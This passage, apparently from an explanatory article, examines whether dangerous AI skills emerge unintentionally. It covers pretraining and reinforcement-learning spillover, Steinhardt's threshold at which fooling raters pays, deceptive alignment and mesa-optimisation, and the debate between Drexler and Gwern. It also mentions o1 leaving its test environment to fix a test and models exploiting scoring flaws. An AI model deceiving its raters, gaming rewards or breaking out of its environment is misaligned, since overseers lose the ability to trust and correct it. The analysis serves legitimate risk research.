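# Can dangerous AI capability emerge without anyone intending it?

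## What it means for a capability to be unintended

An unintended capability is something an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do that its developers did not set out to build. The idea comes up mainly in debates about risk, where the concern is skills such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Researchers disagree about where such skills come from. Some expect them to emerge as a by-product of many small, profitable improvements to ordinary products, while others think they come from companies that set out to build very powerful systems. The answer matters for policy because, if any competent software firm can produce these skills while improving its products, rules for only the few most ambitious laboratories would do little to prevent them. Much of the disagreement is about what "intended" means, since a developer can want one result from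 a training run, expect another, and never think of a third.

### How developers train a model

Today's leading systems are neural networks, in which a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, determines how the system turns an input into an output. Nobody writes the weights by hand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training.

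In pretraining, developers collect an enormous body of data and train the model to predict it. A language model guesses how a passage continues, and an algorithm compares the guess with the real text and adjusts the weights so that the guess would have been a little better. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The only target is to reduce prediction error, but the text covers a wide range of subjects, and predicting it well takes some ability in each. Training tends to keep whatever lowers the error. For example, a model that has picked up some chess can more easily guess the next line of a chess commentary, and one that has picked up how software fails can more easily guess the next line of a security bulletin.

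Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. They give it a task, let it make several attempts, score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Such a check evaluates only the result, not the method. A developer who rewards passing programs hasn't told the model to read error messages or trace a variable through ten files. But attempts in which the model does these things well pass more often, so the update strengthens these behaviors along with the rest of the attempt.

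Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out how this spillover behaves. Take any property that one can score in a model's answers, and call the score *s*. Let *ω* be the factor by which one training step changes the probability of a given answer. The average level of the property, *T*, then changes by

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

the covariance of the two, which is positive when the answers that gained probability also tend to show more of the property. Biologists know this as the Price equation and use it for traits that spread through a population because they go along with fitness. The reward enters only through *ω*, so a property that nobody rewards will spread if it happens to be commoner in the answers that score well. In a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues kept the reward rule fixed and varied how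 closely an unrewarded trait went with the quality of the answer. The trait rose where the correlation was positive and fell where it was negative. The formula also tracked a small language model's tendency to follow a user's wrong hint in arithmetic problems. Following hints is a long way from a hazardous skill, but the derivation is the same whichever property of an answer one scores.

Training cannot spread a trait that appears in none of the model's answers. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes the practical version of this limit, with models that choose between a default tool that usually works (a key) and an alternative (a hammer). When the model seldom switched to the hammer, training had little chance to reward the switch and kept rewarding the key, which cut the model's small initial probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. In runs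 where switching did become common, though, the model learned a general strategy of trying the other tool after the default failed, and applied it to all nine of the experiment's rules at once, including decisions in which it had almost never tried the hammer.

Developers still direct training by choosing the data and building the tasks. A company that builds thousands of programming tasks wants a model that can program, but it never has to list the skills that programming well will turn out to involve.

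### Capability, propensity and danger

A capability is what a system can do when it is directed or moved to try. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that, roughly, a model has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model has aims of its own. Testing for a capability requires a set of test cases and a standard of success, and the choice of cases matters. In their example, testing a man called Kevin on Yuan vases shows whether he can tell Ming vases from forgeries only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Similarly, a model that finds planted flaws in classroom exercises may not find real ones in a bank's software, so a developer can be honestly mistaken about what its own model can do long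 after training has ended.

Propensity is what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference mathematically. In the standard model from educational testing, the chance of success at a task is *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where *θ* is the system's ability, *b* the difficulty of the task, *a* the sharpness of the transition, and *σ* an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only when the propensity is within a certain band. Suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option is the best, worth $15 on average. A timid system takes the sure $10 and a reckless one takes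 the long shot, worth $5 on average, though both may be able to calculate these averages correctly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted behaviour better from capability and propensity together than from either alone.

A dangerous capability is one that could cause large-scale harm if someone, or the system itself, used it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a stricter test, under which a skill becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". On this view, danger depends partly on who is using the system. An explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to a person without centrifuges but more useful to a government that has them. A developer can therefore build a skill deliberately without thinking about its danger, because part of that danger comes from other people's circumstances.

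Dangerous is also different from misaligned, which usually describes a system with a propensity to act against the intentions of its developers or users. A model that does what its user intends can still help a criminal, and a misaligned model can be too weak to do serious harm. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for people to lose control of an AI system altogether: the system must have the necessary capabilities, it must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The dispute over unintended capability concerns only the first condition, and a model's good behaviour is weak evidence of whether it has dangerous capabilities.

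### Four grades of intention

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines that people will pay well for tables, and that the only wood available, or the cheapest, is flammable. Carlsmith counts this as an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much, or more, for tables that resist fire. The example is meant to show how demand can pull developers toward a kind of AI system that nobody specifically asked for, in this case systems that plan strategically. He doesn't specify what the carpenter is thinking, which can be filled in four ways.

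- *Aimed at.* The carpenter wants tables that burn, perhaps for a film set, and would count a fireproof one as a failure.
- *Foreseen and accepted.* The carpenter knows that the wood burns, would gladly use something else at the same price, and sells the tables anyway.
- *Foreseeable but not foreseen.* The carpenter never thought about fire, though a match and an offcut would have settled it.
- *Not foreseeable.* Nobody at the time could have known, say because the wood only catches fire next to a varnish that chemists have yet to invent.

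A maker who aimed for a property would be disappointed if it were absent, while one who merely accepted it would be relieved. Whether anyone foresaw the property can be checked against records, such as a forecast, a memo or a warning in a meeting. Whether anyone could have foreseen it is harder to establish, since that depends on what evidence existed at the time and how much work it would have taken to interpret it correctly. Bengio and colleagues give a demanding standard for capabilities no one could have foreseen in their glossary, which describes capabilities that are hard to predict "even with full information about the training setup".

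The lines between the grades are not sharp. Carlsmith notes, in a footnote about behaviour rather than capability, that the relation between "intended" and "foreseen" is unclear, especially when different levels of probability are involved. The designers of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, did not foresee its every move, but at a more general level they intended its strong play. A designer may also think it quite likely that a system will seek power in unwanted ways, and deploy it anyway. Carlsmith counts that as "unintended" while granting that the choice "isn't particularly principled". The second grade treats this case separately, which distinguishes a company that knew of the risk from one that could not have known. It does not settle how likely an outcome must have seemed to count as foreseen. An engineer who put the chance of a hazardous skill at 5 per cent foresaw it to some degree,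 but much less than one who put it at 90 per cent.

It can also be unclear whose intentions count. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harms from AI with a similar set of questions: whether a unified group built the technology, whether the builders expected a major impact, whether they expected substantial risk, and whether they meant harm. It asks about the group first because sometimes there is no unified group, and so no creator's intention to assess. Even within one company, some people know more than others. In one of the paper's stories, employees see that a profitable product is hurting its users but never find a convenient time to get it changed. Courts have their own tests for what such a company intended, but for tracing where a capability came from, it seems fair to say that the company foresaw the capability once people with the power to stop it had been told.

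### General skill, hazardous skill and harmful event

A grade of intention means little without an object, the thing the developer did or did not intend. Three kinds of object are easily confused: a general skill, such as programming; a specific hazardous skill, such as finding security flaws and writing exploits (working methods of using a flaw to make software do what it should not allow); and a harmful event, such as a break-in at a hospital. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant that becomes very good at finding security flaws. Each combination of grade and object gives a different account of what the company intended.

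| | General skill: programming | Hazardous skill: finding and exploiting flaws | Harmful event: a hospital break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aimed at** | The company wants an all-round programmer and rewards working code. | It adds tasks that reward finding flaws, because customers want to check their own software. | It builds the assistant to break into that hospital's network. |
| **Foreseen and accepted** | It wants only a tool that completes lines of code, expects the training to yield much more, and carries on. | An engineer writes that a model good at finding bugs will also find security flaws. The company releases it. | It expects some customer to attack a hospital sooner or later, and judges the sales worth it. |
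| **Foreseeable but not foreseen** | It trains on short exercises and never checks whether the skill carries over to large programs, though rivals have published results showing that it does. | Nobody tests for flaw-finding, though a rival has reported it in a similar model. | Nobody asks what a thief with a customer's password could do with the assistant. A routine security review would have. |
| **Not foreseeable** | It trains a model only to translate programmers' comments, and the model turns out to program. Nothing like it has happened before. | The assistant exploits a kind of flaw that no human expert had ever described. | Two customers' assistants, each on permitted work, interact through shared software and open a way into the hospital that no review could have found. |

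A real case will seldom fit in one row. Most likely, this company aimed at programming, foresaw or should have foreseen the flaw-finding, and had no idea about the hospital. One critic can then say that the company built the thing on purpose, another can say that nobody meant it to happen, and both will be right, because they are talking about different columns. The AlphaGo difficulty also applies here. An assistant that exploits a kind of flaw nobody had described has surprised everyone at one level of description, but at a coarser level it has done what the engineer predicted in the memo.

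Published work on AI risk agrees about intent for some risks but not others. *The AI risk repository* (2024) is a database that codes risks from the literature by who or what causes them and whether they are caused on purpose. It finds that writers nearly agree in presenting misuse as something humans do intentionally, and unfair discrimination mostly as something an AI system causes unintentionally. Risks from several AI systems interacting are spread across eight of the nine possible combinations of cause and intent, and the most common combination accounts for only 32 per cent of entries. Some of this spread may reflect real disagreement, but some probably comes from asking whether a risk is intentional without saying which part of it.

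### Two accounts of where the danger comes from

On the accretion account, dangerous AI results from many small improvements that people make for ordinary reasons such as profit. A firm makes its assistant better at long tasks because customers give up when it loses track, a competitor has to match it, and both then find that customers also want fewer bugs. Nobody involved wants a system that can break into networks, and most would be happy to sell one that could not. Critch and Russell describe an extreme case in a story about management software that competing companies adopt one after another, until automated firms trade mainly with each other and nobody can shut them down. Evidence would favour this account if hazardous skills turned up in firms with modest aims at about the same level of general performance as in ambitious laboratories, if internal records showed a product reason for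 each step, and if there were grounds to think that the same skills would have arrived not much later had the most ambitious companies closed.

On the deliberate-pursuit account, dangerous AI results from actors who set out to build very powerful systems. Its supporters argue that a system able to do most of what skilled people do could hardly lack dangerous capabilities, so anyone who aims to build one has at least accepted those capabilities. They need not claim that anyone wants break-ins. Carlsmith comes near this view when he puts more weight on the usefulness of planning systems than on the chance that they arise as by-products, though usefulness also drives the ordinary product decisions of the accretion account. Evidence for deliberate pursuit would include a record of developers stating the aim before the capability appeared and spending more on it than their existing products could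 justify. If this account is right, capability jumps would follow decisions to train for those capabilities, and firms that cared only about the next product would lag or catch up mainly by copying.

Much of the evidence will fit both accounts. Suppose a laboratory that openly wants to match human ability in every area finds that its newest model can write exploits, which nobody trained it to do. The accretion theorist will point to the exploits, and the other side will point to the laboratory's ambition. Telling the accounts apart would require seeing the same training at a laboratory without that ambition, or the same ambition at a laboratory without paying customers. Nobody can rerun the industry to test this, so researchers have to rely on comparisons between firms, between models and with older technologies.

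## Arguments that dangerous skills arise as by-products of training

Before researchers had many capable models to compare, the case for by-product capabilities (those that appear although developers trained for something else) rested on reasoning about how a single system learns. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that he expected machine-learning systems to often acquire capabilities "not explicitly designed or intended" simply because developers make them larger. This doesn't tell developers which capabilities to look for, but Steinhardt went on to propose two principles for working that out.

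### Skills that lower prediction error

The first principle is that if a capability would help a model reach a lower training loss, it will probably appear in future models, even if current ones show little of it. Training loss is the prediction error that pretraining reduces. The argument runs in four steps:

1. As developers add data, computing power and model size, the loss falls by a predictable amount, which formulas called scaling laws describe.
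2. Some of the training text is easier to predict for a model that has a certain skill.
3. Training tends to keep whatever lowers the loss.
4. So as the loss goes on falling, the skill will probably appear, whether or not anyone wants it.

The principle fits several abilities that had already surprised people. Larger language models could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, and recognizing the kind of text in the prompt does help a model predict the rest of it. Arithmetic fits too, because some of the training text contains sums.

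The argument for dangerous skills depends mostly on the second step. People write with aims in mind, and they write about other people who have aims. A novel may follow a character's scheme for three hundred pages. A model that represents what a fraudster wants the victim to believe will give a higher probability to the next sentence of the fraudster's email. If a security bulletin prints a faulty piece of code and then the input that breaks it, only a model that can work out how the code fails will predict the input well. Training on text therefore gives some reward for representing what planners, deceivers and hackers do.

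Training may reward a dangerous skill only very slightly. The loss on a single word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a skill raises *p* from 1 per cent to 50 per cent on words that depend on how software fails. The loss on each of those words falls by ln 50, or about 3.9. But if only one word in ten million is of this kind, the average loss falls by about 0.0000004. That change is too small to notice, and the skill has to compete for the model's limited capacity with many patterns that are more common. The by-product argument is therefore much stronger for a hazardous skill that shares most of its parts with an ordinary one than for a skill that doesn't. For example, finding a security flaw takes much the same reading of code as fixing a bug, and the training data is full of people fixing bugs.

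Steinhardt's other principle is that larger models, trained on more and better data, tend to replace simple heuristics with complex ones. Step-by-step reasoning is the standard example. Small models do worse when they write out their reasoning before answering, because the reasoning misleads them, while very large models do better. A skill that looks useless in a small model can therefore become useful in a larger one. In this example, people switched the models to step-by-step reasoning by asking the question differently, but Steinhardt expects training to make similar switches inside a model.

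He applies both principles to deception, which he defines as misleading the people who rate a model's answers, instead of doing the task, because this earns at least as much reward. The definition assumes nothing about what the model intends. Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer that nobody catches gets 6.5, and a deceptive answer that somebody catches gets 1. If the model escapes detection with probability *p*, deception pays when

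6.5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 6,

that is, when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A model able to fool its raters 90 per cent of the time would lose by trying, and one able to do so 92 per cent of the time would gain by trying always. Testers who looked only at behaviour would see honest answers until the model was already very good at deceiving them. In practice the change would be more gradual, because some questions make deception easier than others.

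The calculation doesn't explain how the model becomes that good at deception. Training can't reward an action that a model never tries, as the experiment with keys and hammers showed, and here the model loses five points for each failed attempt. It would therefore have to learn the skill some other way. Steinhardt suggests two sources: pretraining text, which teaches a model how people think, and large amounts of feedback from raters, which also contains information about their blind spots. Deceptive behaviour can therefore appear suddenly only if the underlying skill has already developed as a by-product of training.

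Steinhardt thinks that a model acquires most of the machinery for planning by learning to predict the next word, even if that task gives it no reason to pursue anything further ahead. He grants that such a model probably plans less than one trained by reinforcement learning, but he thinks later training puts the machinery to use. Reinforcement learning scores whole replies, which lengthens the horizon from one word to hundreds. Developers also train models on written reasoning that they have kept because it reached the right answer, so even next-word prediction then favours text with a successful outcome. On this account, pretraining gives a model the ability to represent a plan without anyone asking for it, and later training that developers choose to do turns this into the ability to carry one out.

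### Carlsmith's three reasons

Carlsmith starts from a kind of system rather than a skill, and the systems that worry him have two properties besides high ability. The first is agentic planning, which means that they use a model of the world to plan towards their objectives and then carry out the plans. The second is strategic awareness, which means that their models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and their surroundings. Such a system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use these predictions in its plans. AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not doing agentic planning unless it writes the plan to achieve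 an objective it is pursuing.

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect people to build systems with both properties. One is that such systems would be useful. Running a company, designing an experiment and winning a campaign all involve choosing actions for their consequences, with little room for trial and error. Even a system that only answers questions might do better if it planned what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

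Dangerous skills could also arise because of the training techniques available. Most useful tasks have too little data to train a separate system for each, so developers may find it easiest to train one general planner and adapt it. They might do this by making many agents compete, as in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, where the agents learned to use objects as tools. Developers who train on huge collections of internet text also have no good way to keep a model from learning about its own strategic position.

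The remaining reason is that such skills could arise as by-products of sophistication, which is close to Steinhardt's argument. A system trained to predict text could come to make and execute plans internally, and its designers might be unable to tell. A system might also infer something strategically important from information that looked harmless to the people who supplied it. Or several simple systems could interact in a way that amounts to planning, though nobody designed them to. The version with many companies, in which people gradually lose control, is a separate argument.

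The three reasons imply different degrees of intention. A company that builds planners because they are useful intends them to plan. A company that only wants the tasks done, and trains planners because that is most efficient, knows its systems will plan but isn't aiming for that. Planning could surprise a developer only if it arose as a by-product of sophistication. Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness, and says it would be a substantial comfort if planning systems turned out to have no special advantage. His argument therefore implies that developers would largely intend to build the kind of systems he fears, though not the harm those systems might do.

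The usefulness of planning and its tendency to arise as a by-product of training are not independent reasons to expect AI systems that plan, so counting them as separate evidence would overstate the case. Carlsmith notes that planning is more likely to arise unintended if it is useful, because training that rewards good results tends to produce useful ways of thinking. If planning had little advantage over simpler methods, customers would not pay for it and training would seldom produce it.

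Carlsmith is cautious about inferring that a machine will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. He thinks such arguments have a poor record. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, managed with very little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require it. He also points out that a company could automate a chief executive's planning with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts their earnings, and a third that predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. None of these systems would be trying to run the company, but together they would plan, because engineers had designed the combination to do so.

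### Search inside a trained model

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the by-product worry a more formal shape. Their subject is a trained model that is itself an optimiser, which they call mesa-optimisation. In ordinary training, an algorithm searches for the weights *θ* that do best on the developer's objective:

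*θ*\* = argmax over *θ* of *O*<sub>base</sub>(π<sub>*θ*</sub>),

where π<sub>*θ*</sub> is the behaviour of a model with those weights. The formula is silent on how the model arrives at its behaviour. It might apply a large collection of learned rules. Or it might run a search of its own, and in each situation *x* choose

π<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*) = argmax over *a* of *O*<sub>mesa</sub>(*a*, *x*),

the action *a* that scores best on some objective held in its weights. AlphaGo's designers wrote a search procedure into the program, so its planning was intended in the plainest sense. Learned optimisation would be a search that nobody wrote.

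Training might produce explicit planning for the same reason that it replaces simple heuristics with complex ones. A list of rules is enough for a few similar situations, but the list grows as situations become more varied, and eventually a general method of finding good actions is more compact. Carlsmith cites a biological precedent from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: natural selection favours only reproduction and involves no planning, but it produced humans, who plan explicitly. This is a single case, though, and brains evolved under conditions very unlike those of AI training.

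In the second formula, either the search or the objective it serves can go wrong. The search is a capability, while the objective is a matter of propensity. Most discussion has been about the objective. Filan (2021), for example, introduced an interview with Evan Hubinger by asking how a learned model's goals could differ from the goals that developers used to select it. They could differ because training scores only the results, so the two sets of goals need to agree only on the situations that come up in training. Hubinger and colleagues argue in *Deceptive Alignment* that, with enough training in varied environments, a model might represent the developer's objective accurately, along with the fact that a poor score will lead the training process to change the model. It could then score well without having adopted the objective.

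Such a model would need an accurate picture of its own training and of the consequences of its scores. This knowledge is a large part of strategic awareness, and no developer would have to teach it deliberately. The scenario shows that this could happen, but it gives no way to calculate how often.

### Drexler's world of services

The most developed alternative came from Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that people picture advanced AI as a mind that learns, plans and acts because minds are the only intelligence they know. Drexler proposed looking instead at how companies produce AI. He reasoned that advances in AI will let people automate human tasks a few at a time, and that these tasks include the parts of AI research people still do by hand. He concluded that people can automate AI research in the same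 piecemeal way, and that the more of it they automate, the faster the rest will go.

At the end of this process, AI development itself becomes a service. A client describes a need, and a largely automated industry designs, tests and delivers a system to meet it. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services. An online summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Together, the services could perform at a superintelligent level without any one system having open-ended goals or rewriting itself. People would still build agents as products when they had a use for them.

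Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history, geophysics and engineering. But developers who optimised it for quality and efficiency would end up with a system that spent all its computation on translating, since anything else would be waste. His argument that training removes whatever doesn't help is close to the reverse of Steinhardt's principle that it adds whatever does. Both can be right, and which effect matters more depends on how broad the task is. Knowing how to plan a burglary doesn't help a system translate contracts, but it could help a model that has to predict everything people write, because almost any knowledge is useful for that task.

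Drexler's translator has the relevant knowledge but no tendency to use it for anything other than translation. His argument therefore gives better support to the claim that high ability need not bring a dangerous propensity than to the claim that it need not bring a dangerous capability. Someone who got hold of a translator with expert knowledge of engineering might be able to retrain it for a different job at modest cost.

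Drexler expected services to help people who mean harm, and he warned that services working together could develop unintended behaviour resembling that of an agent. He argued at length that self-modifying general agents, in his view the most dangerous kind of system, offer no compelling practical value. He still thought it likely that somebody would build them unless others actively prevented it, mainly because so many people dream of doing so.

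### Tools, agents and the market

If agents are optional, people could choose not to build them and use AI only as a tool that gives advice. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues on both economic and technical grounds that this arrangement would not last.

The economic half rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it improves. If a human takes a share *h* of the total time, no improvement to the software can make the whole process more than 1/*h* times faster. A trading firm whose human supervisor accounts for half the delay can at most double its speed by improving its software. As the software improves, keeping the human slows the process by a larger factor. If the human takes 10 per cent of the time at first, removing the human makes the process about 1.1 times as fast. Once the software is a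 hundred times faster, removing the human makes the process about 12 times as fast. Gwern adds that the human may stop contributing much anyway. In chess tournaments that paired people with programs, he writes, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided the games from around 2007.

Gwern observes that an agent can always choose only to give advice, as a tool does, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. It can also be better, because a system that chooses which data to collect, or how long to think, learns more from the same resources. A medical trial that can stop early when the answer is clear, for example, needs fewer patients than one of fixed size. The argument is sound but broad, because Gwern counts almost any choice a system makes as an action, even which part of an image to examine. A program can make that choice very well without ever running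 a business or entering a network.

*Tools want to become agents* describes another way this could happen. When someone asks an AI tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool itself. It may be the most capable of them, so the best plan may well be to let it act as an agent. The owner can still refuse, and an owner who agrees has knowingly turned the tool into an agent.

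Drexler's supporters answer that the argument attacks a position he never defended. The services model allows for agents and doesn't need a human at every step. A system that books travel or tests software takes actions, but it has a bounded job and stops when the job is done. Drexler doubts the value of a system with goals of its own that extend beyond any job. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, similarly distinguishes the fixed drives of evolved creatures, which include self-preservation, from the narrow, context-dependent targets of today's AI systems. In a later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler accepts that systems which persistently pursued unbounded goals would tend to gather resources and protect themselves, but he attributes such goals to design choices that developers could make differently.

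This answer works against the claim that markets demand dangerous motives, but does little against the claim that they demand dangerous skills. A customer who hires an agent to test a company's defences wants one that can break in, and the agent has that ability however limited its assignment. The pressure Gwern describes also operates through ordinary purchases, so it produces capable agents even in an industry where nobody wants anything more than faster service. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, "but the pressure will always be there".

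### What language models changed

Drexler published his report at the start of 2019, about a month before OpenAI described GPT-2, the language model that first made many people take general text prediction seriously. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) accepts much of the report but argues that it missed foundation models, which are large general models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. Drexler had asked why anyone would expect an advantage from training a single system both to converse and to drive a car, and the advantage turned out to be lower cost.

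The 2023 review illustrates this with invented figures. If automating each task from scratch cost $1 trillion, companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and reach the others over decades. If instead a general model cost $999 billion and adapting it to each task cost another $1 billion, automating one task would still cost $1 trillion, but automating a hundred would cost about $1.1 trillion instead of $100 trillion. The review concludes that automation could spread much faster than Drexler's picture suggested, that only a few firms could afford to build the general models, and that a flaw in one of them would pass to everything built on it.

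The same cost calculation applies to harmful tasks. If each AI service were built separately, anyone who wanted an expert hacking system would have to pay the full cost of building one, and their aims would be hard to mistake. A developer who builds a general model for other purposes has already paid most of the cost of that skill. This is the strongest economic support for the by-product argument, and it doesn't depend on any theory about goals forming inside a network.

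Readers commenting on the review *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* disagreed about how much of Drexler's forecast had proved correct. One objected to crediting him with predicting millions of AI systems, arguing that the copies of GPT-4 all had the same weights and memories, and that the field had produced three big laboratories with three big models rather than the modular economy Drexler had described. The reviewer replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service, which did not coordinate with its copies to pursue long-term goals. Drexler has conceded that he had pictured specialised systems for specialised services, and that language models weakened his case that a single general system would be too complex to build.

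By late 2026 it is clear that Drexler was wrong on the central technical question, because the leading systems are general models and companies adapt each one to many jobs. It is also clear that he was right that AI would take over AI research piece by piece. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* also counts it as a success that developers now combine several models and other software into larger systems, with "agentic" workflows organised around tasks. In *AI Prospects*, Drexler has since fitted general models into his scheme by describing the generalist as one more specialised role. This keeps his terms but abandons the prediction that made his account reassuring, that broad ability would be spread over many narrow parts.

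Gwern's economic forecast has done better. Developers sell agents because customers want work done, and customers have been willing to let these agents act with little supervision. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It site, a companion to a 2025 book on extinction risk, says that training for effectiveness tends to make systems behave more like agents, and that laboratories also make them agentic on purpose because it is good business. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. Steinhardt had predicted, with over 50 per cent probability, that deception and planning would lead future models to exploit flaws in how people score them, and models now exploit such flaws. But these successful forecasts are hard to credit to the by-product argument alone, because developers have trained models directly on long tasks that require planning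 since 2023, so planning in a 2026 model is mostly intended. The best evidence for by-products remains the older, cruder planning that appeared in models trained only on text.

### From possibility to forecast

These arguments make a good case that training can produce skills nobody intended. Training selects for results and leaves the method open, so it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn only the skills its developers had in mind, and some early language models clearly learned others. The arguments also show that training and customer demand both favor a skill that lowers prediction error on common text, helps with many paid tasks and shares its parts with ordinary work. Programming is such a skill, and a model that learns it also learns a good deal of hacking.

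These arguments are much less informative about how often a given skill will appear. The loss may stop falling before the skill becomes useful, or other skills may account for all the improvement. The architecture also sets limits, since a network with a fixed number of layers can do only so many steps of calculation before it produces a word. Most importantly, several different internal methods may fit the training data equally well, and theory can't yet predict which of them training will find. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk that argues for taking the danger seriously, acknowledges that researchers do not understand very well which methods training favours, so it works through two plausible accounts. In *ML systems will have weird failure modes*, Steinhardt writes that he is usually sceptical at first of thought experiments about deceptive models. Some of his scepticism fades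 when he considers how often scaling has produced surprises, but some remains because the imagined agents do not look much like neural networks.

Predicting when these skills will appear is harder still. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance that planning systems of the kind he described would be feasible and affordable by 2070 at about 65 per cent. That estimate spans half a century, and he offered it as a personal judgement, not a conclusion from his three reasons. Steinhardt's principles likewise give a list of candidates without dates. But now that such a list has been published, a company whose model turns out to plan or deceive can no longer claim that this was unforeseeable, although it may honestly say that nobody could have predicted which model would be the first.

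## Arguments that many small commercial decisions add up to danger

Some researchers see more danger in thousands of firms building and buying AI products for ordinary reasons than in what a single model learns. In their accounts, each product may work as designed and each purchase may be sensible, yet together they cause a disaster that nobody chose.

In 2019 most analysts divided the dangers of AI into misuse, in which someone does harm with a system, and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories concentrate on the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes people's situation and how that situation affects what they do with the technology. Their first example is the European railways before 1914. The trains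 ran as their engineers intended, but on one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as evidence for it.

Their other main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

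Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking how much the risk would have fallen if one person had behaved differently. Where the causes are structural, it would hardly have fallen at all, because somebody else would have done much the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. The Uber crash is a mixed case by this test, since one engineer could have saved a life by leaving the brake on. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary, accordingly warns that a category of risks where structural causes are especially important would have vague boundaries.

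On the accretion account, danger comes from many small improvements made for ordinary reasons. The cause is structural, so dangerous AI would arrive at about the same time even if any one company stopped. But the same could be true if companies were deliberately racing to build the most powerful system, so a structural cause doesn't by itself favour either account.

### Getting what people can measure

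In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described how such a process might go wrong without anyone intending harm. He starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly and badly for goals they can't. For example, a campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether voting for her would help create the kind of society he wants. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap between these two kinds of goals because it makes trial and error much more powerful.

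In one of his examples, a police force that wants less crime might use AI to reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security. At first, the best way to do this is to prevent crime. Later it becomes easier to hide failures, discourage complaints and manipulate the public. People notice and correct the measures, which works for a while. But the system grows more complicated, until nobody can find the right correction without using more AI, which has also been trained on some easily collected measure. Meanwhile, companies use AI in the same way to raise profit, and politicians use it to raise their approval.

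The second part of Christiano's story concerns systems that seek influence. Such a system would score well in training, since good performance leads people to rely on it. These systems could behave usefully for years and then fail together during a war or a serious cyberattack, when nobody could recover from the failure. Christiano writes "I don't know" about how often training would produce such a system compared with one that simply does its job.

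Christiano expects the gradual part of this to be short. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe. In a typical failure, he thought, they would still solve enough of the problem to avoid the most obvious disasters for perhaps only about a year, though it would feel like a long time. Another researcher, Carl Shulman, replied that a world where people had partly lost control would be unstable. People who had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to make better AI and reverse the damage, while people who could no longer do that would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. The story therefore fits the accretion account less well than its slow decline suggests, because on Christiano's timetable much of the change could come in one burst of rapid progress.

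### The production web

The fullest causal chain comes from Andrew Critch, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with office software:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies turn it into management assistants, which study a firm's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions.
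2. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them, and let it.
3. Firms that keep human managers respond more slowly and lose business, so nearly every industry adopts the software.
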